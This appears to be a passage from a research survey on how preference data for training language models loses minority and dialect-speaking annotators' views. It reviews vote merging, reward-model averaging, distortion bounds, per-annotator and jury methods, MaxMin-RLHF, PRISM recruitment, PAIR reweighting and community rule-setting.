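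The measure used in that comparison responds strongly to spelling and form. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English text had almost the same effect as changing the dialect. The comparison does not show that the models failed to understand the problems. The accuracy results are more informative, because African American English lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2.

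Elle gave ten reward models the same problems in standard English and African American English, paired both versions with the same correct answer, and compared the scores. Scores tended to be higher for the standard English version on algorithm problems, but for the African American English version on logic and planning problems. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Mire and colleagues found larger effects, but the findings are compatible because they changed the dialect of the responses, whereas Elle changed only the dialect of the question.

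Elle concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, but the measurements show only that gaps are present at every stage. A gap in a later stage may be left over from an earlier one. Elle trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities arise. To separate the stages, researchers would need to fine-tune copies of one base model on preference data that differ only in how much African American English they contain, or in how many of the annotators speak it.

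Base models already handle African American English worse, so changing the annotators is unlikely to close the gap on its own. Annotators who speak the dialect could help a reward model recognise good answers to questions written in it. They could do less about a base model that handles those questions poorly, because fine-tuning can only favour good answers the model can produce.

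## What happens to minority views when labels are merged?

A developer can recruit annotators from every group a model serves and still lose a minority's views when combining the labels.

### Outvoted annotators

Suppose a fifth of an annotator pool holds one view and everyone else holds the opposite one. If three randomly chosen annotators label each item and the majority label is kept, the minority view wins on about 10% of items. With five annotators it wins on about 6%, and with eleven on about 1%. Collecting more labels per item therefore makes the merged label a more reliable record of the majority's view, but it also removes more of the minority's view from the merged data.

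Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that the people with the most relevant experience may be outvoted. They cite research on gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities discussed labelled aggression differently from graduate students. Such annotators are rare on general crowd-work platforms. Voting can also make labels inconsistent because different people annotate different texts, so the same phrase may be labelled hateful in one post and harmless in another.

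Merged labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which a classifier scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Properly accounting for annotators outside the majority reduced the score to 0.73.

Preference datasets have the same problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public ones either had a single annotator per comparison or merged several annotators' labels into one. The paper calls on developers to release each annotator's labels.

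Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In samples of these disagreements, answer length was a factor in about 40% and an ambiguous prompt in about 20%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Disagreement over whether the model should comply or refuse accounted for only about 5%. Many of the labels that a vote discards therefore reflect real preferences, though often about style rather than values.

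### Averaging inside the reward model

Giving the reward model every individual label does not prevent merging. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that training on pooled comparisons fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the data each group supplied:

P(answer 1 preferred) = Σ (share of group u) × P(group u prefers answer 1)

If 70% of annotators prefer answer 1 and 30% prefer answer 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so the reward model represents the split accurately. The minority view is lost mostly in fine-tuning. The earlier formula for the optimal model shows that fine-tuning multiplies the original model's odds of giving answer 1 by exp(gap/β), where β sets how strongly fine-tuning keeps the model close to the original. If the original model was equally likely to give either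 answer, the final odds with β = 1 are 7 to 3, the same as among the annotators. With β = 0.1, they are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,780 to 1, so the model almost never gives the minority's answer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, emphasise that setting β = 1 does not by itself preserve the annotators' split. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer 1. If the original model favoured answer 1 by 9 to 1, the tuned model favours it by 21 to 1. If the original model favoured answer 2 by 9 to 1, the tuned model gives answer 1 only 21% of the time. In their experiments, the original model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of two sampled answers, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They call the extreme case, in which a minority preference almost disappears, "preference collapse".

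Their remedy replaces the term that keeps the tuned model close to the original with a bonus for variety. Training maximises the average of r(y) − log p(y), where r(y) is the reward for answer y and p(y) is the model's probability of giving it. The maximum is reached when p(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the 70/30 split regardless of the original model's probabilities. But applied to every possible string of text, the bonus also rewarded nonsense, and one small model's output became almost unreadable. The team therefore limited it to answers that were reasonably likely under the original model. A measure of the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model then fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, though both remained well short of a match.

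### Counting preferences without their strength

Matching the annotators' split would still ignore how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when its input omits something that affects people's choices, as it usually omits the annotator's identity. They proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to each of the other answers.

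Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information costs 80% of students one unit of benefit each and gives the other 20% ten units. Including it adds 1.2 units per student on average:

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

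But the answer with the information wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower.

Borda count and majority vote agree when there are two answers but can differ when there are three. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so it wins a majority vote. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. In this example, Borda count helps the minority, whose first choice is B.

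The majority could reverse this result by lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The reward model's ranking matches average welfare in some conditions, for example when annotators share the same values and differ only by random error of the same kind for every answer. It can fail to match when some answers divide people much more than others, and no method can then recover average welfare from comparisons in every case. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

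Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare users can lose because of this missing information. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. A distortion of 2 means users may get half the benefit they could have had.

Their analysis assumes that each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with c times the difference in utilities replacing the difference in scores. The constant c measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With c = 5, someone who values one answer 0.5 above another picks it 92% of the time. Doubling the difference to 1 raises this only to 99%, so a very strong preference looks almost the same in the data as one half as strong.

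In a hypothetical population, a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With c = 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons against any other, because the minority almost always chooses it and the majority only weakly prefers the alternative. Yet its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If each user makes only one comparison, no one can tell from the data which answer is special.

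Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e⁻ᶜ) / (1 − e⁻ᶜ)

This minimum is about 1.1 for c = 1, 2.5 for c = 5 and 5 for c = 10. The usual combination of a reward model and reinforcement learning does worse, as does DPO, which is equivalent in this analysis. When c is large, their worst-case distortion is at least about twice the minimum even without a pull towards the original model, and adding that pull can make it grow exponentially with c. The reward model fits the most frequently compared pairs best and may rank a rarely compared pair wrongly. If the pull limits the trained model to the two answers in that pair, it may produce the much worse one.

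A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. These results describe worst cases built for the proofs, so they don't show how much welfare users lose with real chatbots. They also concern the average over all users, so a method could do well by this standard and still serve a small group badly.

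### Soft labels

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label. If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the label is "60% toxic", and training penalises the model for predicting a different proportion. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fornaciari and colleagues in which predicting soft labels as an additional task improved performance, even on fairly objective tasks such as part-of-speech tagging.

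Researchers now test such methods in a regular competition, Learning with Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes its third edition, which stopped scoring systems against a single correct label. In one of its two tasks, systems predict the proportion of annotators who chose each label and are scored on the distance between the predicted and actual proportions. For example, predicting 75/25 when annotators split 60/40 gives a Manhattan distance of 0.30, because each of the two proportions is off by 0.15. In the other task, systems predict how each individual annotator labelled a text.

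One entry demonstrated that the two tasks are related. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models examples of labels and asked them to predict particular annotators' labels on other texts. Merging these predictions produced soft labels competitive with those of other systems.

The accuracy of a soft label depends on which annotators are sampled. If a group makes up 5% of the pool and five random annotators label each item, 77% of items will have no label from that group. Gordon and colleagues object that even an accurate soft label doesn't identify the dissenters or their reasons. And a moderation system that deletes every comment with a soft label above 50% is still applying a majority vote.

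### Separate predictions for each annotator

Another approach delays merging until after the model makes its predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a version of BERT with shared layers and a separate output for each annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues later extended this design with demographic groups.

The team tested a model that predicts each annotator's label on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with at least three labelling each post. The team compared the majority vote of the model's 18 predictions with the annotators' actual majority vote. The model reached 59.5 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels and 53.5 for 18 separate models. The 18 predictions also tended to vary more on posts that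 had divided the annotators, and training took only about two minutes longer than for the model trained on majority labels.

The advantage was less clear on an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, where the model did better than the ordinary one on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 texts, and for some the model had no examples of a given emotion to learn from. Without the 29 least active annotators, the model did better on four emotions, but the margins were small. This is a problem for inclusion because members of small groups may well be the annotators who labelled the fewest texts.

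Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, tried a lighter design that represents each annotator by a list of numbers, which the model learns and combines with the text. This added less than 1% to the model's size. On four datasets with more than 50 annotators each, this representation and a similar one of annotators' past labels improved predictions by 4% to 17%.

A third option is to group annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that, in a test on several datasets, modelling these clusters outperformed both majority voting and separate models for each annotator, and required fewer models than the per-annotator approach. Clustering by labels rather than demographics makes sense because background only weakly predicts an individual's judgements. But an annotator whose views fit no cluster must still join one, and their distinctive labels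 then count as noise.

All these methods can represent only people who have already labelled something. Researchers have mostly tested them on short texts with a few possible labels, and have often scored them on how well they predict the majority label. Good scores on that measure show that individual labels contain useful information, but not that the final decision treats minorities better.

### Choosing a jury

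Jury learning requires developers to choose explicitly whose views count. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator in a toxicity dataset would rate a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men with seats divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings, and combines the juries' results into a verdict. It also shows how the jurors differed and can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

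Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries that gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they would have had in the original dataset, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. These juries changed 14% of classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone.

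The 14% figure shows that jury composition affects verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better. The 31.5 figure suggests that the dataset contained very few non-binary annotators, so a jury that gives them many seats relies heavily on opinions simulated from a handful of people. Jurors can also still be overruled by the rest of the jury. With this method, the person who allocates the seats decides whose view prevails, rather than letting the makeup of the training data determine it, and others can at least see and question that decision.

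### Rewards that record disagreement

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating changed a model more than majority voting did, but that does not mean the reward model recognises disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores could identify the pairs of answers on which annotators had strongly disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label. They gave one answer a clear advantage whether or not annotators agreed that it was better.

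An answer everyone finds mediocre can get the same single score as one that half of annotators love and half hate. Distributional reward models instead predict a range of scores. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean and a variance, and a large variance indicates disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' models of this type scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at identifying contested answers, and predicted which answer annotators preferred about as well as ordinary models. Another version, which predicts the proportion of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance but too low for a developer to rely on the models to find contested answers.

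Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on Anthropic's 2022 preference data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion behind each judgment. They then scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range instead of the middle. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Using the bottom of the range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

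Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range is a cautious method that suits safety better than inclusion. It penalises any answer that some people strongly dislike, which could include one that a minority badly needs. The variance shows that people disagree, but the developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

### Raising the worst-off group's reward

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al.) builds one such decision into training. It first learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators, without needing their demographics. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This requires several comparisons from each annotator and a record of who made each one.

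Fine-tuning then looks for the model π that maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β × KL(π, original model)

Each group u has its own reward model, which assigns rewards to π's answers y to prompts x. The first term is the lowest of the groups' average rewards. KL measures how far π has moved from the original model. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts π in that group's favour.

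In experiments where GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups, an ordinary reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly when the groups were the same size. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model, by each group's standard. On one pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other, while a model trained with a single reward model on data with a 10-to-1 imbalance won 55% and 45%. However, the max-min method appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on balanced data, which won 56% and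 52%. Across three such tests, the max-min model was ahead for all six groups, but by as little as one percentage point, and each test used only 50 prompts.

In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. The max-min model satisfied both groups, which was possible because a review can be positive and short. The experiment tested whether the method accounts for a neglected preference, but not how it handles preferences that conflict.

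Comparing rewards between groups, as the objective requires, is also difficult. Only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but can make another group look worst off. Developers have to set a common scale another way. *MPO* (2025) also attributes practical limitations to the method and proposes mixing preferences after training instead.

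### Different answers for different groups

A steerable model can adapt its answers to the user instead of finding one compromise for everybody. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a way to train such a model from one comparison per person. People can belong to several groups at once, such as women, parents and people over 60. Training a separate model for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each, since 20 groups allow more than a million combinations.

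Their algorithm instead keeps one mixture of answers for each group. Each user receives a weighted average of the mixtures for their groups. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the mixtures and weights of those groups. With enough data, this matches the minimum distortion of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, instead of only for the population as a whole. Adding groups increases the data requirement only slowly, but reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for one that makes up 10%.

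Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and checked the results against other people's ratings. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the welfare the group would get from its best single mixture by the welfare it actually got. The table gives the average ratio for the worst-served group, and a lower ratio is better.

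| Method | Coffees | Answers to "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, learning a single mixture from everyone's preferences left the worst-served group worse off than picking a coffee at random. This approach raised average welfare but lowered the welfare of several groups. In the second test, a language model rated six fixed answers while playing 16 personas. Random choice did badly there partly because two of the answers were factually wrong.

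Neither test involved fine-tuning a language model, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing an answer. The researchers chose the groups after looking at some of the ratings, and they call both studies exploratory. The method requires information about each user's groups when it generates an answer, which raises questions of privacy and stereotyping. It helps little when a user's tastes are unusual for their groups. Getting a model to adopt a group's preferences may also be difficult, as Elle found when prompting reward models to do so.

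### When groups want opposite answers

A single model that treats everyone alike cannot resolve some conflicts. Brodkey and colleagues give a minimal example in which half of users value only answer A and the other half value only answer B. Any fixed mixture of the two answers satisfies users half the time on average, whereas a model that is told which kind of user is asking can satisfy everyone.

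The same reasoning applies to the 70/30 split. The table shows how often users get the answer they want, assuming that they divide as the annotators did and that each wants only the answer they prefer.

| How the model answers | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives answer 1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Matches the 70/30 split | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Max-min, with equal scales | 50% | 50% | 50% |
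| Adapts to the user's group | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first three rows, the figures for the majority and the minority add up to 100%, so any gain for one group is an equal loss for the other. More data or better reward modelling cannot change this. Matching the split also gives many people the wrong answer, because the model reproduces the proportions without matching each answer to the people who want it. Xu and colleagues suggest reporting "minority regret", the benefit a minority loses compared with a model tuned to its own preferences. On the table's scale, that is 100 percentage points for the first row, 70 for the second and 50 for the third.

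A model can sometimes avoid choosing one view by presenting several or asking what the user wants, but automatic evaluation may not treat these strategies equally. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade answers to ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10 and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9. A developer who trains a model to score well on such a test would discourage it from asking.

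Adapting to the user doesn't help when one decision applies to everyone. A moderator cannot both delete a comment and leave it up, nor can a model both refuse and grant a dangerous request. For such cases, Xu and colleagues propose following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish dissenting opinions. The minority still loses, but its reasons stay on record for anyone who later wants to challenge the rule.

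## How can a pool of annotators be made more representative?

Merging methods can only work with the views that annotators supplied. Jury learning, for example, can give half the seats to women over 60 only if some women over 60 labelled the data. Developers who want such views in a model have to recruit people who hold them. They can also correct the labels afterwards if some groups are still scarce.

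### From a population to a pool

A developer first has to identify the population that the model serves. A model can also affect people who don't use it. A comment filter, for instance, affects people who write comments as well as the moderators who run it. For a chatbot on a city's housing website, the natural population is the city's residents, so a nationally representative pool would be the wrong one.

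The next step is to choose which characteristics to balance. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends using social science research to find characteristics that influence both who takes up annotation work and how people label. If left-handed people are rare among annotators but label like everyone else, recruiting more of them will not make the labels more representative.

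The choice of traits to balance also depends on the task. For ratings of anti-Black posts, for example, annotators' racist beliefs matter more than their race. But beliefs are harder to balance than age or sex because a census does not record them, so the developer needs a good survey to find out how common they are.

Quotas set how many places each group gets. If 13% of the population is 65 or over, recruiters filling a proportional pool of 300 reserve 39 places for that group and turn younger people away once the other 261 are full.

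Several people from each group should label the same items. If women rated one set of chatbot answers and men another, nobody could tell whether a difference in ratings came from the raters or from the answers. A single woman's rating also can't show whether other women would agree with her.

Finally, the developer should record who gave each label, using the same identifier for each annotator across items. The developer needs this record to check consistency, make separate predictions for each annotator and correct for unbalanced groups.

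### PRISM as a worked case

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) followed most of these steps when recruiting people to rate chatbot answers. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. In the UK and the US, Prolific could match samples of at least 300 people to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the team ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places and balanced men and women where possible. Most Prolific workers outside the UK and the US live in Europe or North America, so without quotas they would have filled most of the places.

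Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Each then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

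People's backgrounds influenced what they talked about. Of the many links tested between a personal characteristic and a topic, 11% were significant at a level that chance alone would reach only 1% of the time. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. A narrow pool of annotators who write their own prompts can therefore leave out questions that other people would ask, as well as those people's opinions.

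The model rankings also depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among people in Africa. Rankings based on random samples of 100 people were noisy, so chance may explain part of these shifts.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a panel from the US sample, selected the model with the panel's highest average rating, and checked how well that model suited the whole sample and groups within it. Panels of ten chose an unpopular model more often than panels of 100. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative panels.

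Panels of 100 White people made choices that suited the whole sample better than those of representative panels, but suited non-White people worse. This can happen because White people make up most of the sample and so dominate its average. A developer who checks only average satisfaction could conclude that the all-White panel is better. No choice pleased everybody, and even the most popular model was people's favourite in only 45% of comparisons with up to three others.

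These panels chose between finished models, so the simulation doesn't show how much the same panels would change a model through fine-tuning. The dataset also has limits as training data. Participants wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person judged a given set of answers, and groups' scores may differ because they asked about different things. People's preferences still differed on the nearly identical prompts the team found. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked whether God exists. But such comparisons depend on people happening to ask the same thing.

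Each participant gave about 46 scores over six conversations, which is not much evidence about one person's preferences. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Even the two census-matched samples missed some of their targets.

### Correcting an unbalanced pool

Survey researchers have a standard remedy when too few people from some group respond. In post-stratification, they sort respondents into groups and give everyone in a group the same weight:

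weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Eckman and colleagues adapted this to annotation in a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). Suppose type A annotators are less likely than type B to call a tweet offensive. The population is half A and half B, but each tweet has six labels from A and three from B. The weight is 0.5 / (6/9) = 0.75 for each A label and 0.5 / (3/9) = 1.5 for each B label. Only the ratio between weights matters, so the developer can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. The developer then keeps each A label as it is and copies each B label once, which gives six labels of each type.

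The same arithmetic works for comparisons. In the earlier example about taking a job abroad, a pool of 80 career-minded annotators and 20 others preferred answer A in 76 of 100 comparisons. Of those, 72 came from the career-minded group and 4 from the others. If the population is evenly divided, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the weighted total is

72 × 0.625 + 4 × 2.5 = 55

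This is the result that the evenly mixed pool gave.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on the 3,000 tweets from the experiment on screen layouts. For each tweet, they calculated the share of 12 real annotators who had called it offensive. They then generated labels from two types of imaginary annotators. Type A annotators had a probability of calling the tweet offensive that was 5 to 30 percentage points below that share, and type B annotators had a probability that was the same amount above it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on a balanced set of labels, two unbalanced sets and a set corrected with PAIR.

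Their main measure was calibration, or how closely a model's predicted probabilities match real frequencies. If 70% of people find a tweet offensive, a well-calibrated model should give a probability of about 70%. They measured the average gap between the model's probability and the share of real annotators who chose that label. For offensive language, the gap for models trained on unbalanced labels grew as the two types of annotators differed more. With PAIR, the gap stayed about as small as with balanced labels.

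Accuracy, measured by F1, hardly differed between the four sets. F1 counts only yes-or-no decisions, so a model that predicts 55% and one that predicts 70% get the same credit for a tweet that most people find offensive. Developers who check only accuracy may therefore miss an unbalanced pool. Reward models are probably more exposed to this problem, because fine-tuning uses the size of the gap between scores, not just which answer scores higher.

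The results for hate speech were unclear. Only about 17% of labels marked a tweet as hate speech, and PAIR did not improve calibration. Eckman and colleagues suspect that this was due to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. For example, if 5% of real annotators call a tweet hate speech, the simulation might shift type A's probability down 20 points and the other type's up 20 points. Type A's probability cannot fall below zero, so the two probabilities become 0% and 25%, which average 12.5%. Even a perfectly balanced set of labels would then miss the 5% benchmark. This problem does not arise for tweets that divided the real annotators fairly evenly, and among those tweets PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech too.

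The simulation favoured PAIR by making an annotator's type the only cause of systematic differences in labels. With real annotators, weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels, and demographics often predict labels weakly. Weighting also requires reliable population figures and honest answers from annotators, who sometimes misreport their characteristics.

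Copying labels adds no new opinions. Survey statisticians estimate how many equally weighted responses a weighted sample is worth by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For six labels with weight 1 and three with weight 2, this gives

12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8

After copying, the set has 12 labels but carries only about as much information as eight uncopied ones, slightly less than the nine that people gave. The problem gets worse when a group is scarce in the pool. If a group makes up 10% of the population but supplies only one of 100 annotators, that person gets a weight of 10, and their personal quirks are treated as the group's view. Weighting cannot represent a group that has nobody in the pool.

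Weights can also reduce the influence of a group that is deliberately overrepresented in the pool. For a pool of 300, a developer could recruit 60 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population and give each of their labels a weight of 0.1. The developer can then estimate the group's views fairly well without exaggerating its influence on the merged result.

### What quotas miss

Combinations of characteristics quickly outnumber annotators. Three options for gender, five age bands, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 300 combinations, so a pool of 300 would have one person for each. Developers can match the pool to the population on each characteristic separately, but it could then have the right number of women and the right number of Black people and still include very few Black women. The DIVE experiment suggests that such combined groups can have distinctive views.

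A quota controls how many people join from a group, but not which ones. People over 65 who do paid tasks online may differ from those who don't. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that online crowds in the Global South over-represent educated young men from the upper levels of local society. A developer could therefore fill a quota for India without recruiting any older women from villages. In the United States, by contrast, more than 60% of crowdworkers were women, possibly because some parents can fit the work around childcare.

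Language requirements narrow the pool further. PRISM's participants in Chile and Mexico had to speak English, so they may not represent the many people there who would use a chatbot in Spanish. This is another reason to be cautious about the small experiment that trained models on PRISM comparisons from different countries.

Relevant experience doesn't always match demographic categories. Díaz and colleagues describe a study in which using hate speech labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better-aligned models. A developer who wanted these activists' judgement would have to recruit them specifically, because quotas for gender and race don't select for activism.

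Teams that try to recruit broadly still struggle to get a representative pool. *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Ali, Kocak and colleagues, lists demographic imbalances among the main difficulties with its American and German participants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), from the Community Alignment dataset's team, also discusses obstacles to representativeness in an appendix.

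Recording annotators' sensitive characteristics puts their privacy at risk. Someone who knows an annotator's age, religion, ethnicity and country may be able to identify them, especially in a small group, and the record may also contain their conversations about abortion or family problems. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked the data for personal details, let participants decline to answer, and prohibited users of the dataset from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain.

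A developer could publish only group totals, not individual profiles. This protects annotators better, but outsiders could no longer reweight the labels or test whether a group's views had disappeared.

Díaz and colleagues also warn of "predatory inclusion", in which a project collects data from marginalised people without enough care about how others will use it. They recommend telling annotators in advance how a project will store and publish their data, and their checklist includes whether annotators can withdraw it later.

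### Letting communities set the rules

Even with a representative pool, a developer usually decides what annotators judge and by what standard. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to involve marginalised people in those decisions. They held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four US communities: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

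Experts listed typical themes in abuse against each group. A language model then generated imaginary conversations with a chatbot. For each session, the researchers chose six to ten that were neither clearly harmless nor very toxic. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and rated them again. Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording reflected what participants had said.

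In one of the conversations, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot answers that, after five years in industry, the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it could not judge this and referred the user to someone who could. Several other groups objected to chatbots that sounded too certain or made assumptions about the user.

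The researchers sorted the rules by theme and compared them with early rules that developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows each theme's share of the rules. Some rules count under more than one theme.

| Theme | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
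| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |

The small share for avoiding harm is surprising, since the researchers built the conversations around offensive speech. It suggests that the participants wanted more from a chatbot than protection from insults. But *CALMA* (2025) points out that the STELA researchers chose the dialogues and themes beforehand. The participants might have raised other concerns if they had seen other conversations. For example, none of STELA's rules concerned human rights or the long-term dangers of AI, both of which Claude's rules covered.

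Differences between the communities are also hard to interpret. Helpfulness accounted for 27% of the rules from the Southeast Asian groups and 10% from the women's groups, but those percentages represent only 8 of 30 rules and 2 of 21. Each community had only 9 to 12 participants, and different people might have produced a different list. Bergman and colleagues compared sets of rules, not models trained on them, so the effect on a model's bias is unknown.

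Some later projects also involve communities in producing the material. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a project for testing healthcare chatbots in which community members help create the data and the criteria for judging answers.

### Documenting the pool

Outsiders can judge how representative a pool is only if its developers describe it. *CrowdWorkSheets* lists questions for them to answer about the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis of labels and the release of the data. The questions include whether the communities that a model may affect are present in the pool, how much annotators earned, and how individual answers relate to the published labels.

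Developers also use CrowdWorkSheets to record which perspectives they deliberately favoured or excluded. Díaz and colleagues give an invented example of a toxicity dataset whose developers select people with experience of online harassment and reserve at least 10% of places for people over 65. They also reject anyone who fails to mark certain tweets as toxic. Like OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, this excludes people who disagree with the developers, but documenting it at least lets others object.

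Many researchers still leave out details about their annotators. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers explained how researchers recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. They also often omitted pay and demographic details.

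Reporting improved over the period. The field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and progress slowed afterwards. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

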